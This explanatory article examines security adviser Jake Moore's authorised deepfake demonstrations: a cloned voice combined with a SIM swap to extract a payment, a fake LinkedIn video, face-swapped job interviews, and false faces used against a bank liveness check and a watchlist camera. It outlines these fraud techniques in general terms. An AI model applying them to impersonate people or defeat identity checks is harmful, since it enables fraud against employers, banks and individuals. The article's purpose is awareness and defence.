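# Jake Moore's public demonstrations of deepfake video and voice-clone scams

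## Who is Jake Moore, and how does he stage and publicise these demonstrations?

Jake Moore is a British cybersecurity adviser who uses cheap artificial-intelligence tools to trick companies, usually with the consent of the people in charge, and then explains to audiences how he did it. Most of his recent stunts use deepfakes, which are video, images or sound made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The stunts also use social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up money, access or information, without breaking a technical system.

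Moore is Global Cybersecurity Advisor at ESET, a Slovak company that sells antivirus and other security software and has a British base in Bournemouth. Before that he spent 14 years with Dorset Police, mostly in digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers and phones. Between 2009 and 2016, according to ITPro's *Jake Moore, Eset*, he worked on hundreds of cases and often presented evidence from suspects' devices in Crown Court. The cases ranged from fraud to murder, according to *Jake Moore*, his page at Leading Authorities, a speakers' bureau that takes bookings for him. Conference programmes list him as a "Crime Enthusiast". On his author page at ESET's WeLiveSecurity, *Jake Moore*, he says the highlight of his career was talking and hacking his way, ethically, into a police station.

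### Thinking like a criminal, with permission

Moore wrote in ESET's *Your voice is my password* (2023) that police work taught him to think like a criminal. He believes that the more people do this, "without actually becoming one", the better they protect themselves. When he hears of a crime or comes across a new tool, he wonders whether he could do the same thing and looks for a company that will let him try. His job-interview experiment started with a headline about a firm that had accidentally hired a North Korean cybercriminal. He said on the Smashing Security podcast episode *Meta sees everything, Copy Fail, and a deepfake gets hired* (2026) that he then looked for a company where he could get "permission from the top".

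Moore usually gets that permission from someone other than the person he fools. A chief executive agrees, for example, but the finance director, assistant or interviewer isn't told, because a warning would spoil the test. Moore told Smashing Security that he asked one chief executive not to tell the interviewers, who had offered him a job, that they had been fooled, because he didn't want them to feel silly.

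Moore can find it hard to get consent for his demonstrations. According to it-sa 365, the online magazine of a German security trade fair, none of his acquaintances would take part when he wanted to impersonate a company director, until he persuaded Jason Gault, who runs a British recruitment agency with about 40 employees. In at least one case, Moore seems not to have got permission first. He opened a bank account using a fictitious face and shared the details with the bank afterwards, according to ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity. *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* (2026), on the trade site Biometric Update, reported that a lawyer friend helped him avoid legal trouble.

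### The tools in plain words

A voice clone is an AI model of one person's voice, built from recordings. The software has already learned how speech works from many speakers, and it uses the recordings to capture that person's traits, such as pitch, accent and pacing. The user can then type any sentence and hear it in that person's voice, or speak the sentence and have the software change the voice while keeping the words and timing.

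Estimates of how much audio it takes to clone a voice have fallen. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, put it at one minute in *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025), published by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. Buckley added that paid apps cost as little as $5 to $10 a month and that many others are free. By the end of that year, an expert writing for Fortune (2025) thought a few seconds were enough. A writer for ICAEW who cloned their own voice found that the clone spoke typed text almost at once.

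A real-time face swap replaces the face in a live camera picture while the person moves and talks. It works because the models separate a face's identity from its movement, as Fortune explains, so one person's movements can drive another person's face. For each frame, the software detects the user's pose and expression, draws the other face in the same position, and blends it into the picture. Doing that many times a second takes a fast graphics processor, though Moore says a good laptop is enough. The new face can be a celebrity's or, as in Moore's job interviews, one that belongs to no real person.

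The swapped picture enters the call through a virtual camera, a program that sends altered video to a call application as if it came from a webcam. The people at the other end see only the finished image. Specialists in identity checks call this an injection attack. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) lists the growth of such attacks among five trends expected to raise the risk of identity fraud over the following 12 to 15 months.

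In a SIM swap, an attacker has someone's phone number moved to another SIM card, often by fooling the phone company's staff. This involves no AI. The attacker then receives the number's calls and texts, including the codes that services such as WhatsApp send to confirm who owns an account. The SIM swap complements Moore's voice clone because people have much less reason to doubt a message in their boss's voice if it comes from the boss's own account rather than an unknown number.

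### Two frauds in the background

Criminals had reportedly cloned an executive's voice years before Moore tried it. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent firm. The caller asked for an urgent transfer to Hungary, and the British executive sent €220,000. According to ITPro's *Fraudsters use AI voice manipulation to steal £200,000*, the caller rang again to promise that the parent company would reimburse the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. No reimbursement had arrived, so the executive grew suspicious and refused. By then the first payment was on its way to Mexico and other locations.

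There is little evidence that the fraud involved AI, though accounts usually describe it as the first of its kind. ICAEW points out that the case became public only through the parent firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which withheld the names of the companies and executives. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the voice was synthetic or that of a talented human mimic. Accounts also differ on the purpose of the payment. ITPro says it was for a supplier, while ICAEW says it was to close an acquisition.

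Moore took the report at face value. He told ITPro at the time that he expected a "huge rise" in crimes that use machine learning. He said convincing deepfake video of celebrities had needed around 17 hours of footage, whereas a fake voice needed fewer recordings and was getting easier to make. He also urged companies to verify requests before transferring any money, advice he has hardly changed since. His forecast is hard to test because he gave no number or deadline, but bigger cases did follow. Early in 2020, a bank branch manager in the United Arab Emirates received a call in the voice of a head-office director and complied with a request for $35 million. An official investigation found that the criminals had used voice cloning, backed up by fake emails.

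Nearly every talk and article on the subject now mentions the fraud at Arup, a British engineering firm. Early in 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with what looked like colleagues and afterwards sent about $25 million to a criminal gang. Every other face and voice on the call was a deepfake, and the money left in 15 transfers, according to Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026). Trend Micro, like ESET, sells security products. The Arup case matters to Moore's work because it makes his much smaller thefts look like small versions of a real crime, and it-sa 365 opens its account of the Gault experiment with the $25 million figure.

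### From a bet to a cloned voice

Moore was staging deceptions before he had deepfakes to use in them. In about 2020 a firm in Dorset invited him to debate internet security with its chief executive, who told him, "I bet you can't hack me." Moore accepted the challenge, which he had three weeks to complete, and boasted that he would even get the man's shoe size.

The chief executive would be on the lookout, so Moore approached his personal assistant instead. Moore told ITPro's *What are you giving away on social media?* that he created a LinkedIn profile for an invented employee of the broadcaster ITV, using a generated image of an attractive woman as the photograph. Within two weeks the profile had about 2,000 followers, most of them men. Writing as this employee, Moore then contacted the assistant, mentioned having studied in Bournemouth, and offered the firm a place in a television programme.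 The assistant checked only the profile before accepting.

Moore then used an application form that asked for a shoe size, supposedly because the shoemaker Clarks was a sponsor, and for a password to set up an ITV account. The chief executive had filled it in about 15 minutes later. His password combined his football club's name with his year of birth, both of which Moore could work out from public Facebook posts. Moore revealed this on stage in front of the firm's employees. After the laughter died down, the assistant said from the back, "I told my mum I was gonna be on TV!"

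AI contributed only one photograph to that trick, and a picture of a real stranger would probably have worked as well. Moore still uses the rest of the method. He gets a boss to agree, approaches someone who hasn't been told, uses a story that fits what the target already knows or wants, and then tells an audience what happened.

Moore started using AI partly for fun. He made a deepfake that put his face on James Bond in the trailer for the latest film. He had also hijacked the SIM cards, WhatsApp accounts and social media of people close to him. In 2023, a colleague cloned Moore's voice as a joke. In ESET's *How can voice cloning and WhatsApp be used for fraud?*, Moore says the quality of the clone surprised him so much that he decided to test whether the same software could be used to defraud a small business. He obtained £250 from the business this way and returned it.

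### From the blog to the national press

ESET has publicised that experiment in several formats. Moore published the story on the company's blog on 22 November 2023, and ESET repeated it in its guide for businesses. Moore also presented it in a webinar with the same title as the blog post, *Your voice is my password*, on a channel with about 25,000 subscribers. Leading Authorities still offers the talk and invites organisers to enquire about the fee.

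Moore has presented his later experiments mostly at conferences, where he can give the same talk for a year or more. He gave his talk on defeating facial recognition at the National Cyber Security Show's *Facing reality* (2025) session in April 2025. Almost a year later he gave it at RSAC, a large security conference in San Francisco, and WeLiveSecurity advertised that appearance with an article about tests he had "recently" carried out. Because of this lag, the date of a talk or article is not a reliable guide to when he ran the tests or how good the tools were at the time.

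Moore publicised the job-interview talk in a similar way in 2026. He gave it in March at Tech Show London, whose *2026 Programme* (2026) lists it with the line "Sponsored by: eset", and again in April at the National Cyber Security Show's *Jake Moore* session. In May he told half of it to Smashing Security but kept back the ending because he was about to take the talk round the country. After he presented it at Infosecurity Europe in London on 3 June, The Times covered it, as did the human-resources publication HCAMag in *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real*. Phil Soar, an exhibition-business executive, then retold the Times story as proof that trade shows have a bright future.

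The details vary between retellings. HCAMag reports that Moore built his first fake applicant in a matter of hours, while *Beating 261 competitors* (Sievers, 2026), a write-up of a talk at an ESET conference, reports that the preparation took four months. Neither writer witnessed the work, and both rely on Moore's account.

Nearly every detail of the demonstrations comes from Moore himself, including the victims' reactions and the photographs. "Harry" and "Sally", the boss and the finance director in the £250 case, are pseudonyms, and the bank and the firms that offered him jobs are unnamed. Gault is the main exception. This is no reason to think Moore made anything up, and protecting people he has embarrassed is a decent motive for leaving out names. But when the same story appears in several places, all the versions usually rely on his account.

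Moore has a commercial interest in what he describes, because he works for ESET and fear of deepfakes is good for its business. ESET sponsored the podcast episode on which he appeared, and towards the end of the interview he praised the AI in its products. *Dorset cyber security expert warns us to be wary of AI content* (Harper, 2024) is a milder example from local news. It reported an ESET survey about deepfakes for a regional radio station, with Moore as the expert who explained the danger. However, the advice Moore repeats most often is to ring the person back or meet them face to face, and ESET earns nothing from either.

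The demonstrations, dated by their first known telling where Moore gives no date for the event:

- About 2020: a fake television producer gets a Dorset chief executive's password and shoe size.
- Undated, before the Gault video: Moore puts his own face into a James Bond trailer.
- November 2023: a cloned voice persuades a finance director to pay £250.
- By September 2024: a fake video of Jason Gault appears on Gault's own LinkedIn account.
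- By April 2025: false faces get past a bank's identity check and a watchlist camera.
- 2026: Moore reports two job offers, both won behind computer-generated faces.

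## How did a cloned voice and a faked video of a boss deceive people who knew him?

In 2023 Moore used a voice clone to get £250 out of a small company. By July 2024 he had also posted a fake video of another company's boss on the man's own LinkedIn account, where his wife and business contacts believed it. Both fakes came from accounts that people had good reason to trust, and the story in each suited the boss being imitated, so it is hard to say how much the AI contributed.

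### The £250 voice message

A contact whom Moore calls Harry agreed to let Moore clone his voice and use it against Harry's company. According to Moore's account on ESET's blog, getting a sample was easy because Harry often posted short promotional videos on YouTube. Moore joined a few of them together and fed them to readily available cloning software. Within a few minutes he had a clone that "sounded just like him to me".

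Moore then took over Harry's WhatsApp account through a SIM swap, again with permission. While Harry was at a business lunch on a nearby island, Moore sent a voice message to the finance director, whom he calls Sally. In it, "Harry" said where he was, asked her to pay £250 to the "floor plan guy", a new contractor, and promised to send the bank details separately. The message appeared in Sally's existing WhatsApp conversation with Harry. Within 16 minutes the £250 was in Moore's personal account.

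Moore told the company what he had done and refunded the money. Sally later said she had felt she had "more than enough" verification to make the payment. The company has since added safeguards.

Moore says he succeeded because the phone number was Harry's, the story matched what Harry was doing that day, and the voice sounded like the boss. Only the voice involved AI. Moore doesn't explain how he knew about the lunch, but he knew Harry and had his cooperation. A criminal would have had to find out another way, perhaps from social media or a talkative colleague.

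Harry's consent may also have made the SIM swap easier, but Moore doesn't describe how he did it. He concedes that SIM swapping can be a "rather long-winded" way to make an attack more believable, but says it happens far more often than people might think.

The SIM swap also made Moore less likely to be found out. If Sally had rung Harry's usual number to check while Moore controlled it, the call would have gone to Moore. She would have had to reach Harry another way, such as through someone else at the lunch.

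### Would a typed message have worked?

Moore reports only Sally's reaction to one message, so we can't tell how much the cloned voice contributed. To find out, he would have had to send the same request as text to other finance directors, and also try the cloned voice from an unknown number. In 2024 he told ThinkBusiness, an Irish business site, that he had tested the method "anecdotally" and knew it worked. The experiment shows that a real account, a good story and a cloned voice can work together, but Moore might not have needed all three.

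Fraudsters often succeed without imitating a voice. In "Hi Mum" scams, they text parents, pose as a son or daughter in an emergency, and ask for money. They typically explain the unfamiliar number by saying their phone is lost or broken. Moore could have texted his request from the boss's real number, which would have given him a big advantage over those scammers. But they can text thousands of people and need only a few to pay, while Moore had to convince one particular finance director.

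Scammers seem to find voices useful. The Independent reported that the bank Santander had warned that "Hi Mum" fraudsters had begun to use voice technology. Lilian Edwards, a visiting professor at Glasgow University, told the newspaper that "audio fakes are where it's at" because people are more likely to spot a scam on video.

A voice probably helps most when the account looks doubtful. The Guardian (2024) reported on an advertising campaign for the insect repellent Incognito, whose chief executive, Howard Carter, thought he had agreed a deal with the broadcaster Liz Bonnin but had been dealing with an impostor. Carter found the Facebook profile that approached him "a bit suspect", but he said voice messages that seemed to be from Bonnin "clinched it". He had other reasons to believe in the deal, because he had sought Bonnin's endorsement before and the impostor put him in touch with a supposed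 representative of the Wildlife Trusts, the charity of which she is president. Carter was explaining an embarrassing mistake, so he may have overstated how convincing the voice was. Still, he had a doubt for the voice to overcome, which Sally apparently did not.

A cloned voice can also expose a scam, because it can contain clues that a typed message would not. *How Social Engineering Really Works*, an episode of ESET's podcast, describes criminals who cloned a chief executive's voice and sent messages to several employees asking for their login details. The employees became suspicious because the chief executive's public speaking voice differed from the way he normally talked. Moore ran the same risk when he built Harry's clone from promotional videos, but Sally noticed nothing wrong.

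Sally might well have paid after a typed message, because the sum was small, the account was the right one and the explanation was true as far as she could tell. But someone else could have typed a message on Harry's phone, and the voice may have helped by removing that doubt. The number and the voice would have seemed to Sally like separate confirmations that she was dealing with Harry, though Moore controlled both.

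Moore thinks criminals can get much the same result without a SIM swap. He had recently received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from a friend, an executive at an IT company. Although Moore hadn't saved the sender's number, WhatsApp showed his friend's name instead of only the number. The sender had apparently set up a WhatsApp Business account, which lets the user choose any name, photo and email address. Moore recognized the scam immediately, but he warned that many people would fall for it and that criminals could add a cloned voice.

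Moore doesn't report trying that combination, which would have been a better test of the clone. A message from a new account would have arrived without any of the earlier messages between Harry and Sally, so Moore would have had to rely much more on the voice.

### The break-in at Jason Gault's office

Jason Gault, the subject of the later experiment, is well known in Dorset business. His recruitment agency, TeamJobs, began trading in 2002 and was the county's Company of the Year in 2015, according to Dorset Chamber (2017). He also manages a cycling team and spent four years as a Dorset Police officer, according to Evolve to Succeed (2024), a business podcast on which he was a guest. Moore served in the same force, though there is no sign that they worked together.

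*Real or fraud?* (Sievers, 2024), an article for it-sa 365 dated 10 July 2024, is the main source for what Moore did to Gault. Moore bet that he could get into the boss's office without authorisation, and Gault, who trusted his security technology, accepted. Moore secretly used a hacking tool to copy the code from the radio chip in Gault's staff pass, which let him walk into the building. He posed for the surveillance cameras, and nobody realised he was an intruder. He asked an employee to photograph him with his feet up on the boardroom table. She happily agreed, and Moore sent the picture to Gault, who was surprised.

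Moore did all this without AI. He got through the door with a copy of a genuine pass, and the employee who met him in the boardroom presumably assumed that anyone in the room was allowed to be there. He soon relied on a similar assumption online, where people believed that a post from Gault's account came from Gault.

### A bicycle ride to Australia

Moore next asked whether he could try to hack Gault's LinkedIn account. Gault agreed, and Moore soon got in. Moore then asked to keep the account for 48 hours, and Gault agreed because he was about to go on holiday to Tenerife.

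Moore knew that Gault was a keen racing cyclist, so he used AI tools to make a video of him on a cycling trip. It showed a group of riders who had parked their bikes at a Spanish restaurant on the island. With this scene behind him, the fake Gault told his followers that he loved a challenge and was planning his biggest yet. He said he would cycle to Australia instead of buying a plane ticket, and admitted the plan was crazy.

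More than 4,000 people saw the video within a few hours of Moore posting it on LinkedIn. Many called the plan absurd, but others offered money and equipment, and someone offered Gault a lucrative sponsorship contract. Gault's wife was annoyed and asked why he hadn't told her about the trip. His 14-year-old daughter immediately shouted, "Dad, it's not you."

The response kept growing, and before the 48 hours were up Gault rang Moore from his holiday to say that things were getting out of hand and he wanted to stop at once. Gault later hired Moore to train his staff in security. Moore told Sievers that physical intrusions like this one "make people think" and leave them much more willing to change something.

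### What did the video add?

Moore's story was absurd, but it was in character for Gault. Nine years earlier, VeloUK's *Primera Sports Customer Jason Gault is Businessman to Race Winner* (2015) had described how Gault lost 20 kilograms, completed a 172-mile ride in Belgium and took up racing, with "more races, more challenges" to come. People who had followed his cycling might also have believed a typed announcement, especially if Moore had added an ordinary holiday photograph. LinkedIn would have shown Gault's name and picture beside a typed post too.

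The video reproduced Gault's face and voice in a place that fitted his holiday, which could have reassured anyone who wondered whether he had written the post himself. It probably also attracted more attention than text would have, but without figures for his ordinary posts, it is unclear whether 4,000 views was unusual.

The video also gave people something to find fault with. Gault's daughter saw through the AI-generated man on the screen, but his wife believed the plan for a trip, which Moore could have announced in a sentence, and complained about it. The daughter's reaction fits Edwards's view that video fakes are easier to catch, although one teenager is very little evidence, and she knows her father's face far better than most of his LinkedIn contacts do.

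The number of views doesn't show how many people were fooled. Some viewers may have scrolled past without deciding whether the video was real, and others may have had doubts they didn't voice. Those who called the plan absurd seem to have thought it was Gault's, and those who offered help presumably believed him. But viewers risked nothing by believing a strange announcement. A sponsor would normally want to speak to Gault and agree terms before paying, and the deception might have failed then. Sally paid £250, so her mistake is stronger evidence that this kind of fraud can work, even though the sum was small.

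Both fakes were recordings, so Moore avoided the hardest technical problem, which is making a fake that can respond live. The ICAEW writer who cloned their own voice found in 2024 that audio was "almost too easy" to fake, but that turning a recorded avatar into an interactive one was "no small task". Moore could prepare the voice message and the video in advance and check them before sharing them. Sally couldn't interrupt the message with a question, and Gault's followers couldn't ask the man in the video to turn his head.

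In both experiments Moore also had help that a criminal would lack. Harry let Moore take over his WhatsApp account. Moore quickly hacked into Gault's LinkedIn account himself, but Gault let him keep it and didn't interfere while on holiday. An owner who hadn't agreed to the test might have noticed the intrusion and locked Moore out or posted a warning. The experiments are good evidence of what people will believe once an impostor controls a real account, but weaker evidence of how easily a stranger could get and keep that control.

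### How others told the stories

Sievers contradicts himself on two important points. He writes that "nobody noticed the scam" and later that nobody questioned the video, but his next sentence is about the daughter who did. He also writes that Moore was surprised at how easy it was to deceive friends and acquaintances and "make thousands of British pounds", but he describes only offers of money and no payments.

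The most likely explanation is loose wording, perhaps made worse by translation, since it-sa 365 is a German publication. The difference still matters, because an offer of sponsorship shows that someone was interested, while a payment would show that a fake video had got money from strangers. A payment would also raise a question about consent, since Gault could let Moore use his account and likeness but couldn't agree to a test on behalf of his followers.

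The £250 story has changed slightly in retellings. In ESET's guide for businesses, the "floor plan guy" becomes a "new architect" and the contractor becomes a supplier. The guide also puts more weight on the follow-up message, whereas Moore had written that the voice and the familiar WhatsApp thread were enough to convince Sally. Leading Authorities' blurb for the talk says Moore took the money "completely unnoticed". That overstates it, because Sally made the payment deliberately but didn't notice that the request came from Moore.

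Moore also turned the Gault material into a talk. International Security Expo's *The Rise of the Clones* (2024), the listing for a session on 24 September that year, advertises cloned passes, deepfakes, the spread of misinformation and Moore's "latest escapade". It also mentions hacked CCTV, which isn't in Sievers's story of the break-in.

Sievers based his article on one of Moore's talks and an interview with him. Gault doesn't seem to have given his own public account, and the Dorset press doesn't seem to have covered the experiment, although a fake video of a well-known local boss would have been newsworthy. Moore is therefore the only known source for the sponsorship offers and for what Gault's wife and daughter said.

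## How did Moore pass live job interviews and identity checks with a false face?

After making recorded fakes of Harry and Gault, Moore took on the harder task of deceiving people in live conversation. He won two job offers on video calls as invented people, first a man called Jack Morris and then a woman called Jackie Morris. He has also used false faces against a bank's identity check and a facial-recognition system.

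### Jack Morris

Jack had Moore's real voice and a computer-generated face, which software laid over Moore's own. He was a white man of roughly Moore's age, 44, according to Soar. Moore had tried face swapping a couple of years earlier, but the results looked obviously fake.

Jack's life story gave him an excuse for knowing little about the industry. He had taught for 14 years, then worked in IT for a few, and wanted a career in sales. ChatGPT wrote the CV. Moore set up a LinkedIn profile and used it to connect with people who might be useful. He also forged an identity document, because interviewers sometimes ask applicants to hold one up to the camera. None of the accounts mentions anyone asking Jack to show his.

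The job was at a large IT firm, selling through companies that manage other businesses' computer systems. At the first interview, on Microsoft Teams, Jack met someone from human resources and someone from IT. Moore told Smashing Security that his biggest problem was nerves, because he hadn't been to an interview for a long time and expected the pair to notice the fake. He had lowered his picture quality so that any glitches would look like a poor connection, and he planned to fake a technical fault if the face failed. The three talked about AI at length. According to Sievers, the IT specialist finished by stressing how important cybersecurity was to the company.

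The firm invited Jack back to present his plans for the job. ChatGPT wrote the presentation and offered to put it in the company's brand colours. One of the first interviewers returned with another man from IT, whom Sievers describes as an AI specialist. They talked for 45 minutes, and a couple of days later Jack received an offer of £38,000 a year.

Moore thinks he passed the interviews because the interviewers weren't expecting a deepfake. He says people in his industry know about the problem, but those in human resources often don't. If an applicant's head moves oddly or the sound slips out of sync, they blame the connection. That explanation fits the first interview better than the second, where both interviewers may have worked in IT.

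### Jackie Morris

Moore told the story to ESET's chief product officer, who was unimpressed and thought Moore had just put on another face and used his "gift of the gab". He suggested that Moore try it as a woman.

The colleague had a point, because interviewers judge applicants largely by how well they talk, and Moore talks to audiences for a living. A less fluent person using the same software might have failed the interviews.

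Moore took another four months to prepare Jackie, according to HCAMag and Sievers, or five by his own count on the podcast. He now had to change his hair, build and voice as well as his face while he was speaking, and no single AI system did all of this. He spent much of the time turning his voice into a natural-sounding woman's. He couldn't hear what the people at the other end would hear, so he practised with colleagues. The software also rendered hands poorly, so he kept his out of the picture. He made Jackie Asian, which wasn't part of the dare, and none of the accounts explains why.

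Moore presented Jackie as married to Jack on social media and filled an Instagram account with generated pictures of the couple on a beach with their dog. Real users liked the posts, which made the account look more genuine. Soar thinks her common name was crucial, because anyone who searched for it would find many different women.

Moore began applying for jobs as Jackie in January, apparently of 2026, when many other people were looking for work. He "did get a few interviews", and one set led to a £30,000 offer for a fixed-term marketing job at a technology firm. The firm had received 262 applications and invited four people to interview.

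During the interviews, a program listened to the questions and suggested answers on Moore's screen. Sievers says Moore built it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that it gave him three answers to choose from. Soar writes that Jackie simply spoke the chatbot's answers, but Moore told HCAMag that he used it for questions he might not have been able to answer. Moore's account is probably more accurate, and it implies that he answered many of the questions himself. At the end of one call, the interviewer said she was impressed by how well the candidate knew the subject.

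### The company's own avatar

In one round of Jackie's application, one AI supposedly interviewed another. HCAMag describes an AI screening in which Jackie had to converse with the company's chatbot, while Soar says she spoke to an AI avatar.

Moore's description on the podcast is less dramatic. An avatar spent about half an hour introducing the company, then Moore filled in a questionnaire to show that he had been listening. He passed and went on to meet a real person. He doesn't say which employer this was, but it was presumably the one that offered Jackie the job.

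AB magazine's *How to beat the interview avatar* describes several kinds of automated interview that employers use, including recorded answers to set questions, chatbots that gather information for a shortlist, and live conversations with an AI interviewer, which may appear as an avatar. Jackie's round looked like a live conversation, but if Moore's account is right, the questionnaire decided the result. Nothing he says suggests that the system examined her face or voice. Anyone who paid attention could have passed, so this round is poor evidence that a deepfake can fool an AI interviewer.

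### Did Jackie beat 261 people?

Jackie got the offer ahead of 261 other applicants, but the deepfake could have helped her beat only three of them. The company eliminated the other 258 before any person interviewed her, when it was judging her by her written application and perhaps her social media.

A dishonest applicant could have used ChatGPT to invent a career and then shown their own face at the interviews. Moore's false face hid who he was but didn't improve his answers. Hiding who you are matters a great deal to a criminal who is using a stolen identity or has to match a photograph, but much less to someone who is only lying about their experience. To measure what the false face added, Moore would have had to send some equally fictitious applicants to interviews without one.

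It is also unclear how often he failed. He says he applied "everywhere" as Jackie, and Sievers mentions several applications, but nobody gives a total or says what happened in the other interviews. Two offers from three applications would be alarming, while two from a hundred would still show that the trick can work, though a criminal would have to apply many more times.

Tech Show London's *The Deepfake Interview* (2026) advertised that Moore had passed a live interview under a false identity "not once, but repeatedly". The claim is true even counting only Jack, who passed two interviews, but it doesn't show what share of Moore's attempts succeeded.

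HCAMag slightly overstates the result when it says two companies "hired him". Moore turned down both jobs, so he never faced the checks between an offer and the first day of work, when employers normally ask for proof of identity. His forged documents might have failed those checks. He believes a fraudster could keep a remote job for at least a month before anyone noticed, but he didn't test that.

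### What did the personas cost?

Coverage of the story repeated a cost of $50. HCAMag first gives this as the price of all the software, then explains that the voice tool cost $50 and the face-swapping site was free. It also says Jackie needed more sophisticated software than Jack, but doesn't give a separate price for whatever changed her hair and body. The accounts don't mention any subscriptions for ChatGPT, Claude or Photoshop, which Moore used to make the forged document.

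The software also needs a powerful computer. Moore first told Smashing Security that almost any laptop would do, then corrected himself and said it needed a fast graphics processor. Sievers calls a very powerful graphics card the only significant investment. Neither gives a price. Someone who plays demanding video games may own one, but anyone else would have to spend far more than $50.

In *Project Havoc*, the security consultancy JUMPSEC tested live deepfakes of real people and found that the tools cost little or nothing, which supports Moore on the price of the software. The tools' frame rate had risen from between five and ten frames a second to about 30 since early 2026, and the small remaining delay came mostly from the graphics hardware.

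Moore's time was probably the largest expense. HCAMag gives a figure in hours and Sievers gives four months for building Jack, but they may be measuring different things. Moore could have produced a face, a CV and a forged passport in an afternoon. Sievers also counts the answering program and the LinkedIn networking, which would have taken longer. Sievers may also have attributed to Jack some of the work Moore did for Jackie, since HCAMag mentions the answering program only in Jackie's interviews. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with Tech Show London's claim that AI can create fake identities "in seconds".

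Nobody reports how many hours Moore worked on Jackie during those four or five months. If he spent one day a week on her for four months, that would be about 17 days, worth roughly £2,500 at the salary the first firm offered Jack, or one month of Jackie's pay before tax. This rough guess suggests that the experiment cost much more than $50, but still little enough to tempt a criminal who could hold the job for a few months. A gang could also reuse the software and experience for its next applicant, as Moore did to some extent when he moved from Jack to Jackie.

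### Who agreed to the experiment?

Moore told Smashing Security that he knew the first firm's chief executive and got his agreement before putting the application together. The chief executive was curious about how well the company's hiring process worked. HCAMag also says Moore applied with permission.

Sievers gives a different order of events. He says Moore applied, secured an interview, and only then began to worry that he might be committing a crime, so he contacted the managing director and told him the plan. If so, the company had already spent time on a false application before anyone there agreed to it. The podcast is probably more reliable because it has Moore's own words. But Sievers had heard Moore give the talk, and it's hard to see why he would have invented the worry about breaking the law.

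None of the accounts mentions consent at the second firm. Moore describes applying everywhere in a busy January, which sounds like an ordinary job search rather than a test arranged with a particular boss. HCAMag reports that he never told either firm he had duped it, which also suggests that nobody at the second firm knew. But this is weak evidence, because the report can't be quite right about the first firm, whose chief executive heard from Moore as soon as the offer arrived. Moore may have had permission that no reporter mentioned.

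Before the Gault experiment, according to it-sa 365, Moore immediately realised that a test that could cause financial damage needed the supposed victim's consent. If he did not get the second firm's consent, he had relaxed that rule. He took no salary from the firm, but its staff spent several rounds of interviews on a woman who was never going to start work.

Real applicants also had something to lose. Jackie took one of only four interview places, and the person who came fifth may have needed the job. When she turned the job down, the company could have gone to its second choice, if that person was still available. A chief executive's permission wouldn't have settled this, because he could agree to waste his company's time but not the other candidates' time.

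### Should he have told the interviewers?

The first firm's chief executive wanted Moore to come in and tell everyone what had happened, since the experiment was supposed to educate people. Moore refused, to spare the interviewers' feelings. He compared the experiment to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff, which can upset the people who click on them. He told the company he was turning down the job because another one had come up.

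Moore's concern was reasonable. Only three people seem to have interviewed Jack, so even an anonymous announcement would have embarrassed them in front of colleagues. But Moore or the chief executive could have told the three privately, and explained that the test was meant to assess the hiring process and that most people would have been fooled. Psychologists who deceive volunteers in experiments normally tell them the truth afterwards, partly because people have an interest in knowing what someone has done to them.

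The case for telling the interviewers the truth became stronger once Moore started showing the interviews in his talks, with the faces blurred and the voices changed. His audiences, often from human resources, have been learning from a mistake that the interviewers haven't been told they made. HCAMag has since published Jack and Jackie's names, pictures and salary offers. An interviewer who remembers either of them could now learn the truth from a trade publication or a conference talk, which is surely worse than hearing it from Moore.

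### False faces and machines

Moore's talk on facial recognition covers three tests.

In one demonstration, Moore wore smart glasses that helped him identify the people he looked at. WeLiveSecurity reports that he did this in a public space and received names and social media profiles within seconds. Biometric Update reports that he walked around his office while a colleague ran commercial facial-recognition software and passed him the results. These may have been separate trials. The difference matters because strangers in a public space would have had no chance to consent.

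Moore opened a bank account with an invented face by using a doctored identity document and feeding an AI-generated video into the bank's liveness check, which is meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. He closed the account straight afterwards. After he disclosed the method, the bank blocked it.

For the last test, Moore talked to security staff at London's Waterloo station and added himself to a facial-recognition watchlist. He walked through the monitored area while software put Tom Cruise's face over his in the live camera feed. WeLiveSecurity reports that the system failed to recognise him.

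An ordinary passer-by couldn't do this, because face-swap software on a laptop or phone doesn't change what a station's camera captures. A suspect would need access to the video between the camera and the recognition system. Neither account explains how Moore got that access, and the National Cyber Security Show's promise that he would "walk past the system undetected" doesn't mention that he would need it.

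The bank account and the job interviews are more worrying because the applicant supplies the camera. The bank and the interviewers had asked Moore to send the pictures himself, so he could show them a false face without breaking into anyone's video system.

### The research on deepfake calls

At the RSAC conference in March 2026, Moore said he was also researching deepfake calls and that "it can really fool people", according to Biometric Update. He doesn't seem to have published any results under that description. He may have meant the Jackie interviews, which were deepfake calls he had not yet described in full.

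He may instead have been planning to impersonate a real executive. In June he told HCAMag that someone who looked and sounded like a chief executive on Zoom would have "a good chance" of getting an employee to obey. That would be harder than passing as Jack or Jackie Morris, who only had to seem like plausible strangers, because the employee would know the real boss and could ask about last week's meeting.

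## What lessons did Moore draw, and does other evidence support them?

Moore at first advised companies on how to check payments, but his advice is now mostly about verifying people's identities. He also thinks that people rarely notice deepfakes and that detection methods soon stop working. In 2024 he predicted that criminals would sell deepfakes as a service. Research and reporting from 2025 and 2026 mostly support him, though his own examples are weak evidence for his claims.

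### From two signatures to passkeys

After the £250 payment in 2023, Moore gave fairly ordinary accounting advice on ESET's blog. He told business owners to double-check any payment request with the person who seems to be making it, and to have two employees sign off as many transfers as possible. A second sign-off helps only if that employee checks the request independently. If Sally had forwarded the voice message to a colleague, the colleague would have heard the same convincing clone of Harry's voice.

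By 2024 Moore wanted people to be suspicious of more than payments. He told Sievers that he knew of no tool that solved the problem and recommended "zero trust", a network security principle under which a system checks every request, even one from inside the company. Moore wanted people to treat each other the same way, especially over money, and to ask why a request was arriving now and why it had come to them. He also told them to listen to their intuition. This advice is odd because he keeps showing how easily intuition fails, but he repeated it in 2026, saying he wanted more people to have "spider senses".

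His advice in 2026 was more technical. According to Biometric Update, he told the RSAC audience to assume that anyone could manipulate video, and to combine several signals of identity, such as a person's device, location and behaviour. He also recommended passkeys. A passkey is a secret key stored on a person's phone or computer that replaces a password, so a fraudster who copies the person's face still doesn't have the device needed to log in.

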